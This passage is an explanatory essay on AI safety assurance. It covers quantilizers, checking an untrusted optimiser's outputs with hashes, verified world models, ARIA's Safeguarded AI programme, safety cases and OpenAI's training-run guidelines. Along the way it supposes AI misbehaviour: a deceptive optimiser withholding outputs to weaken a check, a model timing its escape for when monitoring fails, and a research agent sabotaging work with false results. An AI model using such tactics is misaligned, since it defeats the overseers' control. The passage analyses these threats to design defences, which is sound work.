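Evidence about the goal could help here, because a good ranking may hold on inputs that nobody has tested. A quantilizer that ranks every harmless action above every harmful one will do no harm as long as harmless actions make up at least a fraction q of the base policy's probability. With q = 0.1, it would still be safe on an unfamiliar input where the base policy does harm 90% of the time. If the ranking is reversed, the quantilizer will do harm every time, even if the base policy does harm only 10% of the time.

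The ranking doesn't have to be perfect. Let u be the share of uses that are unfamiliar, and r the probability that the quantilizer does harm on one of them. The total risk is then at most

Nwp/q + Nur

where w now covers only the familiar inputs. With u at one in 1,000 and r at 2%, the bound rises from 15% to 17%. The pessimistic imitator that asks people for help would reduce the second term, because it hands many unfamiliar cases to a person.

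Nobody has a method for measuring r. The success rates in AuditBench measure how often an auditor finds a planted behaviour, which is a different quantity. Evidence about the goal alone wouldn't be enough to determine r, because r also includes honest mistakes like the power-grid agent's.

### Setting q from the accuracy of the proxy

The company chose q by hand in this calculation. Soft optimisation, a proposal that extends Jessica Taylor's theorem on quantilizers, instead derives the strength of selection from evidence about how good the proxy is.

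A simple version shows how. Suppose the proxy score and the true value of an action both range from 0 to 1, and they differ by at most k on average over the base policy. A developer can estimate k from labelled examples held back from training. A standard statistical inequality turns that estimate into a generalisation bound, which is an upper limit on the average error for new cases from the same distribution. Quantilizing multiplies the average error by at most 1/q, so the expected true value is at least

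(average proxy score in the top slice) − k/q

A smaller q raises the first term but increases the possible error. If the base policy's proxy scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the top slice averages 1 − q/2, and the guarantee is best at q = √(2k). With k = 0.02, the best q is 0.2, which guarantees an expected true value of 0.80. With a proxy four times as accurate (k = 0.005), the best q halves to 0.1 and the guarantee rises to 0.90.

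The full proposal replaces the single proxy with a learned probability distribution over possible utility functions. The generalisation bound limits how poorly this distribution predicts the true values, on average over the base policy. The system chooses the policy with the best worst-case performance across all utility functions consistent with that limit. This policy is often a quantilizer, but in some toy examples it also avoided the highest-scoring options because their scores were too uncertain.

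Loose bounds would make such a system too cautious. The proposal cites a theoretical upper bound of about 16% on the error of a network that reads handwritten digits, but the network's actual error was about 1.8%. If k were the bound instead of the actual error, the simple version would set q to 0.57 instead of 0.19.

The weakest premise is that the generalisation bound still applies where the system is used. The bound is an average over familiar situations, so it has the same problem as p when the inputs change. The proposal's answer is that uncertainty about values is easier to learn than the values themselves. A system could follow a simple rule, such as being less certain about an outcome the more it differs from the training examples, and would then avoid strange outcomes without having a label for each one. This seems reasonable for outcomes that look strange, but it offers less protection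 from a harmful plan that resembles the good examples.

In an online discussion of the proposal, one reader pointed out that almost any way of restraining a system, such as a KL penalty, is optimal against some worst case. Developers therefore have to decide which worst case matches the danger they face. The proposal's author agreed, and argued that they should guard against optimisation favouring options whose value the proxy overestimates.

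The proposal also tries to avoid the compounding that comes from quantilizing each step. The system would choose its first action from the distribution implied by quantilizing over whole plans, then choose each later action given the earlier ones. Another reader doubted that designers could often split a distribution over plans into steps this exactly. If the split is only approximate, the guarantee for the whole plan is approximate too.

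### Checking outputs from an untrusted optimiser

All of this assumes that the system really samples from its base policy. *How to safely use an optimizer*, a forum post, considers an optimiser that may be working towards a different goal and can't be trusted to sample anything. It proposes that users check each output and make dangerous ones too rare for the optimiser to find. The method has four steps:

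1. Set a threshold, and call every output that meets it acceptable.
2. Pick a random hash function, which assigns each possible output a number from 1 to m.
3. Ask the optimiser for an acceptable output to which the function assigns the number 1.
4. Check both conditions before using the output.

Suppose there are 10³⁰ acceptable outputs, of which a million are dangerous, and m is 10¹². About 10¹⁸ acceptable outputs will have the right number. The chance that at least one dangerous output has it is at most a million divided by 10¹², or one in a million. Even an optimiser with access to the hash function can't return a dangerous output with the right number if none exists.

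This protects users in a similar way to a quantilizer, without needing any evidence about the optimiser's goal. If m is close to the number of acceptable outputs, only about one acceptable output will qualify, so the result is roughly a random draw from the acceptable set.

The weakest premise is that dangerous outputs are far rarer than acceptable ones. The post argues that dangerous outputs should be rarer because a plan to take over the world is very hard to devise. A commenter replied that the worst dangers may come from what a plan leaves out. In the commenter's example, an AI system produces a plan for curing cancer that stores its data in the cloud. Nobody remembers to change a default password, and strangers copy the AI model itself. Such an omission requires no cunning, and most plans for a complicated project might contain one.

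If one acceptable plan in ten had this flaw, about 10¹⁷ flawed plans would have the right number in the example above, and a hostile optimiser could return one every time. A larger m would lower this risk, but not below the 10% risk of a random draw. With two qualifying plans, the risk would be about 19%, much like best-of-2 with a hostile judge.

The post's author answered that ordinary security failures are easier to prevent than the schemes of a superintelligent adversary. Users could keep the optimiser offline and run its plan on other machines. They should also use the method only for tasks where most acceptable outputs are safe, a restriction the author thinks applies to all forms of soft optimisation. Someone therefore has to know the rate of harm among acceptable outputs, which is p.

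Users also have to choose m without knowing how many acceptable outputs exist. If the optimiser returns nothing, they may be tempted to lower m, and a deceptive optimiser could withhold outputs until m was low enough. The author suggests comparing several optimisers and regards the whole method as a last resort.

### World model, specification and verifier

A more ambitious approach is to check what a system's actions would cause. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that, if the world model is right, the system meets the specification. It can do this before or while the system runs.

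Suppose a warehouse robot must not hit a person standing in an aisle. If it is moving at speed *v* and brakes with constant deceleration *a*, it needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop. At 2 metres per second, with a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared, that is half a metre. If every permitted move leaves more than this distance between the robot and the person, the robot can't hit them. The verifier only has to check this one inequality, not how the robot's planner chose the move.

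This guarantee doesn't depend on w, because it holds for every situation that the world model covers. But the model covers only situations in which people stand still, so if the person starts walking towards the robot, the two may collide even though the proof contains no error.

The framework's weakest premise is its dependence on the world model and the specification, and Großmann's objection about open environments is based on that dependence. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British research programme based on these ideas, Nora Ammann accepts that trust will increasingly rest on specifications and assumptions as machines take over the search for proofs. She proposes world models that can represent uncertainty nobody can express as a probability, new tools that show people the edge cases and hidden assumptions in a specification, and a monitor that compares what happens with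 what the model predicts. The monitor would help in the warehouse example only if it noticed the person walking while the robot still had room to stop.

The programme has moved away from its original aim. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government funding body, published the first plan in early 2024, hoping to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees and so persuade people to deploy powerful AI only behind a gatekeeper that verifies its actions. Ammann now thinks that timely international agreement on this is less likely. AI has also advanced faster than expected, so the programme has moved £18 million from adapting AI models to building tools for verification.

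The first applications are in cybersecurity, where the AI system produces software and a proof about it, and a small trusted program checks the proof. ARIA (2025) said it chose this field because it needed to make an impact sooner and results come faster in information technology. It also pointed to an American military research project that had used formal verification a decade earlier to make software meaningfully secure. Verifying software is much easier than verifying the effects of a general-purpose agent, so success in cybersecurity would support only part of the original plan.

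David Dalrymple, who launched the programme, has become its technical adviser, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. The work on tools was fully funded by May 2026, and the programme is due to end in late 2027. In August, ARIA was still inviting proposals for applications but expected to fund only a few.

### What a safety case is

A developer with evidence from proofs, test records and audits needs a way to combine it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. In its safety case, the imaginary company would claim that its agent is unlikely to do serious harm in a thousand uses, and would support each term of the calculation with separate evidence.

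Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, describes how engineers start by drawing a boundary between the system they are responsible for and its environment. Early on, they also define an operational design domain, the conditions under which they claim the system is safe. This domain limits the safety claim in the same way that the set of input distributions limits a distributional guarantee.

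Long argues that both steps raise unsolved scientific questions when the system is a highly capable AI. The reused accounts in the AISI incident show why the system's boundary might be hard to draw. Counting them as part of the system makes the developer responsible for material on someone else's website, but if they are left out, the safety case may miss a way for one run to affect the next.

### A case based on debate

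In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Marie Buhl and colleagues at AISI outline how evidence about a system's honesty could fit into such an argument. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it by reporting false results. Developers train the agent through debate, in which AI systems point out flaws in each other's answers to help a judge. The argument has four premises, two about training and two about deployment:

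- The agent has become good at debate.
- An agent that is good at debate is mostly honest.
- The agent won't become much less honest in use.
- The setting in which it works can tolerate some errors.

Continued training during deployment supports the third premise. The fourth premise makes perfect honesty unnecessary, but it also limits where the argument applies. An agent that gives false answers 1% of the time would give about ten in every 1,000. A research team might be able to tolerate that if the errors are small, but not if any one of them could cause a disaster.

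The second premise looks weakest, because a debater might win with a misleading argument whose flaw the judge can't find. Buhl and colleagues present the case as a sketch and identify open research problems that must be solved to make it convincing. Even then, it would establish only honesty, which is a narrower target than verifying a complete ranking of outcomes.

### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

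Developers usually discuss safety cases as a condition for deployment. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), however, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three kinds of safeguard in the guidelines. The first is better training, in which developers remove flawed tasks and avoid rewarding models for cheating. They also track whether models recognise when they are being tested, and set levels of recognition that would block further progress. The second is containment, which includes having OpenAI's own models repeatedly try to break out of their test environments. The third is live monitoring, with an alert that can pause a run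 automatically. The guidelines don't cover deployment.

They also let several people object. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, explains that a second team member must write a dissent looking for weaknesses in the safety case, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and each can veto the run. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the argument, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI would need a plan for pausing every affected run.

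OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that by 18 November it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to its next stage. During training, it relies mainly on containment and monitoring, because it can't yet rely on a model's alignment to prevent harm. Its frontier training runs have no live internet access. As models gain wider access in deployment, their alignment becomes more important to the safety argument.

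Layers of protection add less safety if they tend to fail together. Suppose a model escapes containment in one run in 1,000, and monitoring fails in one run in 100. If these failures are independent, undetected escapes occur in one run in 100,000. But a model with the goal of escaping might wait until monitoring fails. In the worst case, every escape would go undetected, at a rate of one run in 1,000. A developer who multiplies the two figures is therefore making an assumption about the model's goal, even if the safety case doesn't state that assumption.

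The weakest premise of OpenAI's proposal is that anyone can yet write a rigorous safety case for a frontier model, and OpenAI acknowledges this weakness. It calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and accepts that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed. It proposes to start with current best practice and revise the guidelines as it learns more.

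In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the guidelines as a large improvement on current practice, but doubted that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He was wary of relying on a list of known risks. He also wanted OpenAI to count an attempted violation as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it or the model abandoned it. Such attempts would be evidence about the model's goal, and a count of successful escapes leaves them out.

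### Whether a safety case should decide the pace

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) objects to making safety cases the main control on AI development. Under the policy he criticises, a company may deploy a model if it can convince outside auditors that the model is safe, and must halt development if it can't. He argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements while under heavy pressure to let development continue. He expects them to approve dangerous models, which would then be officially labelled safe.

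He also argues that the policy applies at the wrong time. Thieves could steal a model or the methods behind it before the company deployed anything. A company that promises to stop only when danger is close may stop too late, and other companies have little reason to believe the promise. OpenAI's proposal partly addresses this objection by requiring a case during training, but it doesn't address the first objection, because a case for training also needs evidence that may not exist.

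Westover supports risk assessment as one input to broader decisions about AI development. As a stopgap, he suggests rules that don't depend on judging an individual model, such as barring companies from using models less than six months old for AI research. This would give researchers time to develop a science of risk assessment. He acknowledges that pacing development by safety case could halt it for too long, delaying the benefits of AI or letting an adversary get ahead. A fixed delay could cause the same problems, but nobody would need to know p, w or r to enforce it.
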